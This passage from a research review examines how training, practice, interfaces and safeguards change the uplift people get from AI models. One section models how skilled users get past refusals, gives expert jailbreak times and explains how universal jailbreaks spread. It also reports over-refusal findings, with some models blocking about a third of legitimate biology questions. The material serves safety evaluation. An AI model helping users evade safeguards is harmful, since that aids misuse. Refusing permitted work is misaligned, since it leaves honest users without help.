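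The second trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, took place in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025. All the doctors took a course on using AI before random assignment. The trial's registration, Akhtar's *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (2025), describes at least ten hours on using GPT-4o, prompting it, and evaluating its answers. LUMS, the university in Lahore that ran the trial, says the course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong.

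| | United States | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who finished | 50 | 58 |
| Course in AI use | None | Both arms |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Control arm | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Treatment arm | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Uplift, adjusted (95% interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Model alone | 16 points above control arm | 11.5 points above treatment arm |

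The uplift was about 25 points larger in Pakistan, but the trained Pakistani doctors did not do better with a model than the untrained American ones. With a model, the Americans scored 76 percent and the Pakistanis 71. The larger difference was in the control arms, where the Americans scored 74 percent and the Pakistanis 43. One trial's figures are medians and the other's are means, but that can't account for a gap of 31 points.

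Doctors who score 43 percent unaided have far more to gain from a good model, with or without a course. The trials also differed in the model, the time limit and the graders, and probably in the references that doctors normally use. The Pakistani doctors had agreed to take a long course on AI, so they may have been keener on it than most doctors. Any of these differences could have changed the uplift. The trial in Pakistan also had no untrained doctors for comparison.

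One comparison favours training. The model alone beat the American control arm by 16 points, and doctors who used it gained 2 points, about an eighth of that lead. In Pakistan, the model alone beat the control arm by about 39 points (27.5 + 11.5), and doctors who used it gained 27.5 points, or 71 percent of the lead. The course may have taught the Pakistani doctors to get more out of the model. But doctors whose own answers are weaker also have more reason to accept the model's, so the larger share could have come without a course.

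Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might have helped the American doctors. Unlike most of the law students, all 22 doctors whose chat records survived had used the model. Those who already used it more than once a month gained 5 points (−7 to 16), and the rest lost half a point (−8 to 7). The difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is little evidence either way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, notes that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, which also include doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, built the guidance into the tool instead.

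The Pakistani doctors did better than the model in 31 percent of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. The course may have helped the doctors notice these, or any competent doctor might have noticed them. Another trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave some doctors advice containing errors and others error-free advice. All of them had taken a 20-hour course, so the trial can measure how much bad advice harms trained doctors' diagnostic reasoning, but not whether training reduces that harm.

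### Better models or better prompts

People also learn to use a model without any course. Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured this in *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts* (2024). They asked nearly 1,900 people to make at least ten attempts at reproducing a target picture as closely as possible with an image generator. One group used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and another used its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which model they had. A third group used DALL-E 3 with a language model that automatically rewrote their prompts.

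People with DALL-E 3 produced closer copies, and they also wrote longer, more descriptive prompts. To separate the two causes, the researchers took the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them through DALL-E 3. Let Q(P, M) be the average quality of the images when model M receives prompts P, with the numbers 2 and 3 marking the version of DALL-E:

Q(P₃, M₃) − Q(P₂, M₂) = [Q(P₂, M₃) − Q(P₂, M₂)] + [Q(P₃, M₃) − Q(P₂, M₃)]

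About half of the improvement came from using the better model with the old prompts, and about half came from the new prompts. A developer who tested the new model only on prompts written for the old one would therefore have missed about half of what users gained.

How much credit goes to the new model and how much to the new prompts depends partly on the order of the calculation. If the calculation instead started by giving the new prompts to the old model, prompts that exploit abilities only DALL-E 3 has would appear to contribute little. Because the two changes work together, no single division is correct.

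Image copying is also an unusually good task for learning by trial and error, because participants could see after every attempt how their picture differed from the target. A novice who asks a model about a failed experiment may wait days to find out whether the answer was right, and a patient may never find out, so the half-and-half split probably overstates how much people would adapt in those settings.

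Automatic prompt rewriting did not replace users' own adaptation. People whose prompts were rewritten by a language model still did better than people using DALL-E 2, but their advantage was 58 percent smaller than that of people who wrote their own prompts. The rewriting sometimes changed the intended meaning of a prompt.

### Hours of practice among software developers

The best-known argument about practice concerns a METR trial of 16 experienced software developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly chose which of 246 tasks the developers could use AI on, all from projects the developers knew well. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected to save 24 percent of their time,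 and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20 percent.

Critics replied that the developers were still learning Cursor, which fewer than half had used before the trial. They argued that METR had measured the slowdown from learning the tool, and that developers with more practice would have been faster.

METR's data give only limited support to the idea that practice increases the uplift from AI. Developers did not get noticeably faster with AI over their first 50 hours or so with Cursor, which is evidence against quick learning. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI, but one person is weak evidence. People are also more likely to keep using a tool that works well for them, so hours and speed could be correlated even if practice taught them nothing. METR accepted that large benefits might appear only after several hundred hours, which its trial could not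 test.

*We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports on a second trial, which METR began in 2025. Its results at first seem to support the critics. Developers who returned from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI than without it, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. The returning developers may have done better because they had gained experience since the first trial.

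But the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 26 points, nearly twice the difference. The AI tools had also improved a great deal since early 2025, so better tools could explain even a real change among the returning developers. To separate the effect of practice from that of better tools, METR would have to test today's practised users on the old models, as Jahani's team did with prompts.

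Some developers refused to take part in the second trial because they might have to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the results may understate its benefit. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers the trial weak evidence of how much.

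### Prompting skill, AI literacy and knowledge of the field

Courses in AI use often teach prompting skill, AI literacy, and knowledge of the field together. AI literacy is broader than prompting skill and includes understanding how models work, what they get wrong, and when to rely on them. Knowledge of the field is what a biologist or a lawyer would know without AI.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tried to find out which of these affects uplift. They asked 179 students, mostly engineers at Texas A&M University, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. In an exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 56 percent and the others scored 48 percent. The exam measured what people learned with the model, which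 may differ from how well they perform while using it.

Anand and Idan found that students' skill in using AI significantly changed how much ChatGPT helped them (P < 0.05), while their grades (P = 0.59) and prior knowledge of the subject (P = 0.2) had no significant effect. They call this skill AI interaction competence and define it as skill in prompting a model, checking its answers and refining them, so it combines prompting with part of AI literacy. Beginners in the subject gained more than advanced students, but only if they were good at using AI.

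Anand and Idan's study is the most direct evidence that skill with AI affects how much people gain from it, but it has weaknesses. They first list this skill among the things students rated themselves on, but later state that they inferred it from behaviour. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine from the group with it, and the analysis includes only those who finished. Anand and Idan recommend short training in AI use, but none of their groups received any.

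In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned three kinds of extra help to beginners who had ChatGPT: more study time, permission to study with one another, or a roadmap of the subject. Those who had to study four hours a day instead of three scored 37 percent, compared with 38 percent for beginners without extra help. This is one of the few randomised tests of more time with a model, although it added only three hours in total. Beginners given the roadmap, which listed the topics to study and their order, scored 45 percent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The roadmap seemed to help most those who were weakest at using AI, and knowing what to ask about may make up for some lack of skill in asking.

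Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, had 85 people ask GPT-4o how a household could cut its energy use, and found almost no differences between users grouped by how they rated their own AI literacy and knowledge of energy use. Only one of 20 measures differed significantly between the groups (P = 0.037), and AI literacy drove that difference. Even if there were no real differences, 20 independent tests would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. The study also had no group without the model, so it can't show whether the groups' uplift was the same.

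Teaching AI literacy can make people more cautious. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, randomly assigned 274 people to a video on the history of AI or to an interactive tutorial in which they played a language model in training. The tutorial raised their self-rated AI literacy and cut the odds that a chatbot would persuade them to give money or pick a particular hotel by 42 percent (odds ratio 0.58, interval 0.35 to 0.96). This is useful against manipulation, but the study did not test whether people also became better at tasks with AI. If they became warier of good advice too, the tutorial would increase under-reliance.

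These studies give weaker evidence that knowledge of the field changes uplift, perhaps because of the tasks. ChatGPT can explain the basics of language models fairly reliably, so students had few errors to catch. Knowledge should matter more when a model gives plausible wrong answers, as in the DNA cloning tests. Even then, people have to use what they know. In the 2023 experiment, 84.5 percent of the consultants without AI solved the misleading business case, so most of those with GPT-4 could have solved it themselves, yet many got it wrong.

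## Refusals and the skill of getting past them

Training and practice can help people get better answers from a model, but only when the model answers. When it refuses, a user needs jailbreak skill, the ability to get answers to requests that developers want the model to refuse. People differ in this skill and in how long they will keep trying, so the same released model may help one person a great deal and another not at all.

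### A filter on users

A refusal lowers uplift only for people who cannot or will not get past it. Let q be the probability that a user gets an answer despite the safeguards, V the uplift that the answer gives that user, and W the uplift if the model keeps refusing. The uplift from a released model is an average over everyone who uses it:

U = average of [q × V + (1 − q) × W]

W is zero if refused users go back to their own methods without losing time or effort, and negative if they have wasted hours on the model. It can also be positive, because some products pass a blocked request to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, when its safety classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as the less capable Opus 4.8 when they do.

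In this invented example, W is zero.

| Users | Share of users | q | Uplift without safeguards (V) | Uplift with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first refusal | 70% | 0 | 20 points | 0 points |
| Keep trying but have little skill | 25% | 0.4 | 20 points | 8 points |
| Skilled at getting past refusals | 5% | 0.9 | 40 points | 36 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.145 | 21 points | 3.8 points |

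The safeguards cut average uplift by 82 percent but skilled users' uplift by only 10 percent. Skilled users make up 5 percent of all users and account for nearly half of the remaining uplift. With the same model and safeguards, a group split evenly between persistent and skilled users would average 22 points of uplift. A low average is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly distinguish the average improvement for typical users from the worst-case uplift for determined bad actors.

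Safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 refused 33.1 percent of a set of legitimate biology questions and its Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0 percent, while Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update cut the number of biology queries that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. A student whose question is refused may open a textbook instead, while someone planning harm has more reason to persist. Safeguards could therefore reduce uplift more for honest users than for malicious ones.

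Mahato considers the refusal rate too coarse a measure because it rises both when safeguards block dangerous requests and when they block everything. Selectivity, the share of risky requests blocked minus the share of matched harmless requests blocked, is a better measure. A Claude Opus model scored 55.3 points, so its refusals did separate the two kinds of request, even if they also blocked many harmless ones. The study had no human participants, and the "uplift" in its title refers to benchmark scores.

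A refusal does not always withhold the information. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that the model sometimes opened with a refusal and then gave part of the answer. On one task, every attempt contained a refusal, yet the average score was above zero. Counting refusals can therefore overstate how much information the safeguards block.

### Trials with and without safeguards

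Researchers can take jailbreak skill out of a trial by giving participants a model that doesn't refuse. Anthropic has done this in several trials that gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control arm had basic internet resources, and the treatment arm also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic did this to get a more accurate picture of the model's maximum capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people in each group. Trials with groups that small can reliably detect only very large differences.

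Removing the safeguards sets q to 1 for everyone, so the result estimates the uplift people would get if the safeguards failed completely, for example because someone stole the model. The public may get far less help from the released version. The result also isn't a true maximum, because participants can still ask poor questions or reject good answers. The models in the 2025 wet-lab trial ran without safety classifiers, and participants still got little help from them.

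A trial with a released model measures the help its participants can actually get, refusals included. But a low result could mean that the model knew too little, that it refused, or that the participants used it badly. In RAND's cyber trial, half of the participants with AI met a refusal, but no group used a model without safeguards, so the trial can't show how much the refusals lowered the results. Results also go out of date when the developer changes the safeguards or someone finds a new way round them. Volunteers may also give up sooner than people who mean harm, or try more freely because nobody will report them to the police.

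Amazon's trial suggests a way to combine the two designs. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with a pre-release model and some with only the internet. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10 percent of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for plans that participants revised with the model's help.

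Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then trained the model against the relevant requests and updated its content filter, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The first result therefore applies to a version of the model that the public never had.

A retest that stays below the thresholds does not show that uplift is zero. Gupta and colleagues corrected strictly for their many comparisons, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks in this kind of study. The Amazon team also tried to balance the groups by level of experience with language models. This keeps experience from biasing the comparison, but measuring experienced users' gains would require a separate estimate.

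A trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to no model, the released model, or the same model without safeguards. The difference between the two groups with a model is how much the safeguards reduce uplift for people like the participants. Outside researchers can rarely run such a trial without the developer's help, but Anthropic's release of the same model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes such a trial possible in principle.

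Researchers also need to state which safeguards they removed. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the biology content filter switched off, but the model's trained refusals remained. The model refused so often on most of the protein-design tasks that the testers could conclude little from the remaining answers.

Refusals also affect model-alone scores. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who ran the Agents' Last Exam test reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks and that the system switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, so they had to report the mixed results separately. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page gives Fable 5.2's scores with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise. If researchers compare participants with a model-alone score that includes refusals, the elicitation gap will look narrower than it is.

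Trials that give novices an unrestricted model may become less important. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company's assessment therefore focuses on whether its models can replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. Once a developer assumes the unrestricted model helps novices, the help novices get from the released version depends mostly on its safeguards.

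### The 89.6 percent finding

The best-known claim about novices and safeguards comes from the Scale AI study, in which people with access to several models did much better on biology questions than people without them. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards. They write in the abstract that these participants "reported little difficulty", but the data support only the weaker wording.

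After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The suggested questions asked whether they had felt stuck, and when the model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but none asked about refusals. A language model then labelled the texts, using "jailbreak difficulty" when a participant described struggling with safety filters or refusals. That label applied to 10.4 percent, and the remaining 89.6 percent did not describe such a struggle.

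The figure has some value because the question about frustration gave people who had struggled a natural place to say so. But it doesn't distinguish participants who never met a refusal from those who got past several or those who gave up and didn't mention it. Like the study's other percentages of this kind, it also matches a total of 77 cases (69 of 77) rather than the 57 participants.

Another of the study's labels, "LLM refusal", suggests that the texts may not be a reliable guide to refusals. It appears for 24.7 percent of participants with models and 22.1 percent of those in the control arm, who had no model. A few control participants may have broken the rules or been recalling earlier tasks, but in most cases the label was probably picking up something else. The study's tool logged every query except those to Gemini Deep Research, and counting refusals in those logs would have been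 a better way to find out how many participants met one and what they did next.

Many of the questions may not have triggered refusals. SecureBio, which wrote several of the tests, says that its virology test leaves out overtly hazardous material and that its molecular biology test covers methods essential to any laboratory in the field. In SecureBio's results, refusals varied widely by model. With the content filter off, GPT-5.5 refused no questions on those two tests and 0.1 percent of those on the human pathogens test. GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent of the pathogens test, while Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 percent of it and more than half of the molecular biology test.

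Few participants in the Scale AI study used Opus 4, and participants could choose among several models, so one model's refusal did not have to stop them. The clearest case of refusal was the long virology task, which two models mostly refused when the researchers tested them without participants, but this was only one of the study's many tasks.

The participants may also have been unusually good at dealing with refusals, even if they were novices in biology. Zhang and colleagues write that some had experience in evaluating language models and in prompt engineering, but don't say how many. They also write that the participants included expert red teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave.

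The study shows that the safeguards of 2025 did not prevent a large uplift on these questions, but it can't show that novices get past refusals easily, because nobody knows how often they were refused. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, since a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. They give no figures for this, and wrong answers would also harm the honest users who received them.

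### Effort as a measure

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they had examined. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Differences between models appear only when testers measure how much effort it takes to get past refusals, not just whether it can be done. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past the refusals of both, but needed 10 minutes for one and more than 7 hours for the other, about 40 times as long.

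Progress in blocking biological requests does not extend to everything else. The institute found that some recent systems took very little effort to jailbreak, and that requests outside biology were often much easier to get through. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same research, the speaker said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse requests and far less for other harmful ones. Models whose files anyone can download were particularly hard to protect. More capable models were not reliably better protected (R² = 0.097), and the institute thinks safeguards' strength depends mostly on how much developers invest in them.

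The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the most recent figure, reporting in May that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This can't be compared directly with the seven hours because it concerns a different kind of request, so it doesn't show whether biological safeguards have improved since.

All of these times come from experts. The institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack but gives no estimate. It also cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

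Effort has a second advantage, which is that researchers can compare it with how much time people are willing to spend. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build a model of uplift on this comparison. Let r be the number of harmful requests a person needs answered, Q the number they would make per week without safeguards, and E(r) the time they spend getting past safeguards to have r requests answered. If p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after time t without and with safeguards, then:

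p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The safeguards delay success by E(r) but don't change the eventual chance of success. The annual risk is the number of attempts times the damage from each success times the average of p(t) over the time people are willing to invest. Uplift is the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it.

Suppose a project needs 40 answers, a person would request 10 a week, and anyone who gets all 40 has a 10 percent chance of success. These numbers, like those in the table, are invented, and the example leaves out the chance of succeeding without the model.

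| Safeguards | Total time | Share of people willing to spend it | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks | 30% | 3% |
| Add 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 20% | 2% |
| Add 8 weeks | 12 weeks | 5% | 0.5% |

A person with enough patience can get past both sets of safeguards, but the stronger set prevents five-sixths of the successes and the weaker set only a third. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring E(r) separately for each member of a testing team, which would show how much people differ as well as the average. They would also count the time a banned user needs to regain access, since bans add effort beyond the hours spent at the keyboard. Their model makes six assumptions, including that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They write that some of these assumptions are false, without saying which, and that the inputs are very uncertain.

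### How one person's success spreads

The 40-fold difference reflects both the strength of the safeguards and whether the expert could reuse an existing discovery. In the 10-minute test, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public, while in the 7-hour test, the expert had to develop a new attack. If the new attack became public and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next person might need only minutes.

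Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on any request and that software can apply, or that a person can apply trivially. Finding one may take great skill, but using it takes almost none. Let s be a user's chance of getting past the safeguards unaided and h the chance that a working method has reached them from someone else. Then:

q = s + (1 − s) × h

Suppose an expert has an 80 percent chance of getting past a refusal through skill alone, and a novice has a 5 percent chance. When no method is circulating, the expert is 16 times as likely to get an answer. If a circulating method gives both a 60 percent chance of success, independent of their skill, the expert's overall chance rises to 92 percent and the novice's to 62 percent. The novice's chance has risen twelvefold without the novice becoming more skilled. Once the developer fixes the weakness, the method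 stops working and the expert is again 16 times as likely to get an answer.

Jailbreak skill is an awkward moderator because it is less stable than knowledge of a subject like biology. A participant's chance of getting past a refusal depends partly on what strangers have discovered, whether the participant has heard about it, and whether the developer has dealt with it. A questionnaire about past experience measures only some of this. An interaction between skill and uplift in one month's data may be gone the next, even with the same people and the same model. If participants compare notes, one person's discovery can raise the scores of a whole treatment arm, and the analysis can no longer treat their results as independent.

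Developers can keep h low by finding weaknesses before they spread widely. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper pays people to report weaknesses, updates its safeguards every day, and keeps its testers working after release. In a simulation with example numbers, risk crossed the danger threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because a serious attempt to cause harm takes a long time. A developer that responded within a month would have been in time. Clymer and colleagues note that a month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

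## Chat windows, guided tools and agents

The interface also affects how much skill a person needs, because it determines how the work is divided between the user and the model. In a chat window, a doctor has to think of what to ask. A tool built for diagnosis may need only the patient's notes, and an agent may need only a goal. Users can still make mistakes with each of these.

### What an interface decides

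A café owner might have a spreadsheet of two years' daily sales and want to know whether opening on Sundays has paid off. The data could be misleading because some days appear twice and Sunday opening began in June, when the café is always busier.

In a plain chat window, the model has only the owner's description of the file or the few rows they paste in. It suggests a formula, and the owner runs it in the spreadsheet and copies back any error message. The owner also has to think of the next question, notice if a number looks odd, and decide when the answer is good enough. If the owner never mentions June, the model may not allow for the season, just as the models in the Oxford medical trial gave advice based on incomplete descriptions.

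A guided tool is a program built around a model for one kind of task. Its designer makes many of these choices in advance. The tool might read the whole file, flag the duplicated days, ask whether anything else changed when Sunday opening began, and finish with a standard report. The owner has to answer the questions correctly but doesn't have to think of them. The tool will be of little use if the designer didn't foresee the owner's problem.

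With an agent, the owner states the goal and gives access to the file. The agent writes and runs code, corrects its own errors, and stops when it has an answer. The owner still has to say what "paid off" means, since extra revenue may not cover the extra wages, and judge whether the result is believable. An agent may remove the duplicates correctly but then compare summer Sundays with winter Mondays, and the mistake may be hard to see in a neat chart.

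| | Chat window | Guided tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What information reaches the model | What the user types or pastes | What the tool reads or asks for | What the agent finds in the files and tools it can open |
| Who breaks the task into parts | User | Designer | Agent |
| Who runs the tools | User | Tool | Agent |
| Who checks the result | User | Built-in checks, then user | Agent, then user |
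| When the work stops | When the user stops asking | After the last fixed step | When the agent finishes or the user halts it |
| Where the user most needs skill | Describing the problem, following up, carrying out advice, checking | Choosing a suitable tool, answering its questions | Setting the goal, checking the result |

Real products mix these types. Many chat products can now read files and run code, and some agents stop to ask questions. A study that reports only that its participants "used a chatbot" therefore leaves out much of what could have affected their results.

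### Guided tools built on the same model

Researchers can measure the effect of an interface by giving people the same model through different interfaces. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-4 in high school mathematics classes. Nearly 1,000 students in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. One group practised with GPT Base, a plain chat window. Another used GPT Tutor, which looked similar but included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

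*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that during practice, students with GPT Base did 48 percent better than the control group and students with GPT Tutor did 127 percent better. Students with the guided version therefore performed about 1.5 times as well as those with the plain one (2.27 / 1.48). When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base did 17 percent worse than those who had never had access. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this.

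GPT Base sometimes gave wrong answers, and students copied them without understanding them, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The teachers' input may explain most of GPT Tutor's advantage during practice, while the hints may have protected learning. The trial changed both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Its results show that an interface can produce large uplift while people have the model but leave them worse off without it.

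A guided tool also seems to have helped doctors. Plain GPT-4 had barely improved doctors' diagnoses in the American trial by Goh and colleagues. Everett, Bunning and colleagues then built a version of GPT-4 for working through diagnoses, described in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They changed only its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They tested it with 70 US doctors, who had an hour for up to six written cases.

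The doctors copied each case into the tool in full, so the model received almost all the information in it. Some saw the tool's diagnoses before giving their own. The others wrote down their own answers first, pasted them in with the case, and then decided whether to revise them. The tool set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis, and invited further discussion.

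Doctors scored 85 percent when they saw the tool's opinion first, 82 percent when they saw it second, and 75 percent with conventional resources alone. The model by itself averaged 87 percent, so the doctors gained about 10 or 7 points of its 12-point lead. In Goh's study, doctors had gained 2 points of the model's 16-point lead.

Everett and colleagues did not have a group with plain GPT-4, so their case for the guided tool rests on this comparison with the earlier trial. The comparison is fairly close, since both trials used the same cases and scoring, and unaided doctors scored about the same in each, as did the model alone. But 32 percent of doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent in the later one, where a facilitator also showed every participant how to use the tool. The 75 percent baseline also comes from the first answers of the doctors who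 later got the tool's opinion, so their improvement may include some gain from taking a second look.

Doctors needed little prompting skill to use the tool. Of the 43 doctors who answered first, 14 typed nothing beyond the required input, but all 14 changed their answers after reading the tool's output. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores in this group rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The order of the steps affected the model too. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's own list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3 percent when the model had. Telling the model to ignore the doctor's answers did not always work. Here, showing the model those answers gave it more information but made its second opinion less independent.

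A trial at Google isolated the system prompt more cleanly. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, offered people in the company's health app help in preparing for a doctor's appointment. Everyone got the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the same app. The control chatbot simply answered health questions and kept a summary. The guided version asked about the visit, explained what was likely to happen, and suggested questions to raise. (Google calls it an agent, but it led people through set steps in conversation, which makes it a guided tool.)

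Clinicians who did not know the study's design rated 67.2 percent of the guided conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6 percent of the others. Among users who answered a survey, 73.8 percent of the guided group felt prepared, compared with 57.0 percent of the control group.

The researchers randomly assigned 5,960 people, but only 802 had a conversation that counted in the analysis, and the survey covers about half of those conversations. The people who kept using one version may have differed from those who kept using the other. Clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with users' own ratings, so people who felt prepared were not necessarily well prepared. The trial also had no group without AI, so the uplift from either version is unknown.

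In all three trials, researchers tested a tool on the task they had built it for. A plain chat window may do better than such a tool on a problem its designers did not foresee. Some researchers are trying to give users guidance without limiting them to one task. In *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that finds instructions that worked in a person's past chats and offers them for new tasks. They tested it on stored conversations, so its effect on people's performance is still unknown.

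### Voice and video in a laboratory

A chat window is awkward for someone whose hands are busy. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory at first thought that people new to lab work would do better with spoken and visual instructions. While designing the pilot study that became *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could listen, speak and watch through a camera.

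The volunteers found the model distracting and mostly went back to the text instructions. Some complained that it interrupted too often with questions, or that its voice annoyed them. Others struggled to point the camera at their work. The model also told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, so often that the researchers named this the "red-button" problem.

For the pilot itself, the researchers switched to typed questions and OpenAI's o1 model, with a mode that searches the web at length. This seemed to solve the problems, though participants said the long answers slowed them down. The model and the interface changed together, so the improvement can't be credited to text alone. The researchers still expect voice and video to matter for a future laboratory assistant.

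The pilot had ten participants, all laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience. Five had o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Over three days, they had to put a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Anyone who failed could try again.

| | Control arm | Treatment arm |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
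| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Test confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The treatment arm did better on every measure, but the final difference was one person. The larger difference on the first attempt is also weak evidence, because a lead at least that large would occur about 26 percent of the time if the model had no effect.

Experts also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by helping them write another prompt. This made sense in a pilot meant to find out where people struggle, but it made up for some of the gaps in skill that the study might otherwise have revealed. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to measure uplift well, because most people could do it without the model.

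### Agents compared with experts

An agent can avoid some of these problems by doing the work itself, at least for work done on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from SecureBio, tested how well agents do this in biology. The team gave eight models a command line, programming tools and biology software, and compared them with biologists who had a doctorate or similar experience and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours per task, could not use AI, and spent 175 hours in total.

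One task was to design DNA fragments that would join into a longer sequence, and another was to program a laboratory robot to join them. The experts averaged 33 percent on the design task and 20 percent on the robot task. All the agents beat the median expert on both. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent on design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 percent on the robot task. Opus 4.6's result is less certain because it refused more than half of the design attempts and the researchers adjusted the scores for refusals. The expert averages are also rough, since only 12 people took the design task and nine took the robot task.

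In the Scale AI study, novices with several models but no agent scored 77.8 percent on a fragment task from the same benchmark, far more than these experts did, although the two studies tested different people and models. On this kind of task, an agent may be able to add at most about 20 points to what a novice can score through conversation.

ABC-Bench scores measure how agents perform without a human user. The researchers stated each task exactly, chose the software, and defined a correct answer. A novice using an agent on their own problem might leave out a requirement or set the wrong goal, and the agent would then competently carry out the wrong task.

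Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini. A person gave the model the manufacturer's instructions, photographs of the robot, and a list of what each container held, then passed back any error messages until the model's program ran without errors. All three experiments produced the right DNA. The model did better than it had in simulation, probably because it had not always tested its own work there. Passing back error messages takes no knowledge of biology, although the person still had to know which facts the model needed.

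### A chatbot and an agent on the same model

RAND's two cyber studies changed the model along with the interface, so they couldn't isolate the effect of using an agent. The trial in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing so. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses with help from GPT-4.1. Half had an agent that edited their code directly, and half had a chatbot.

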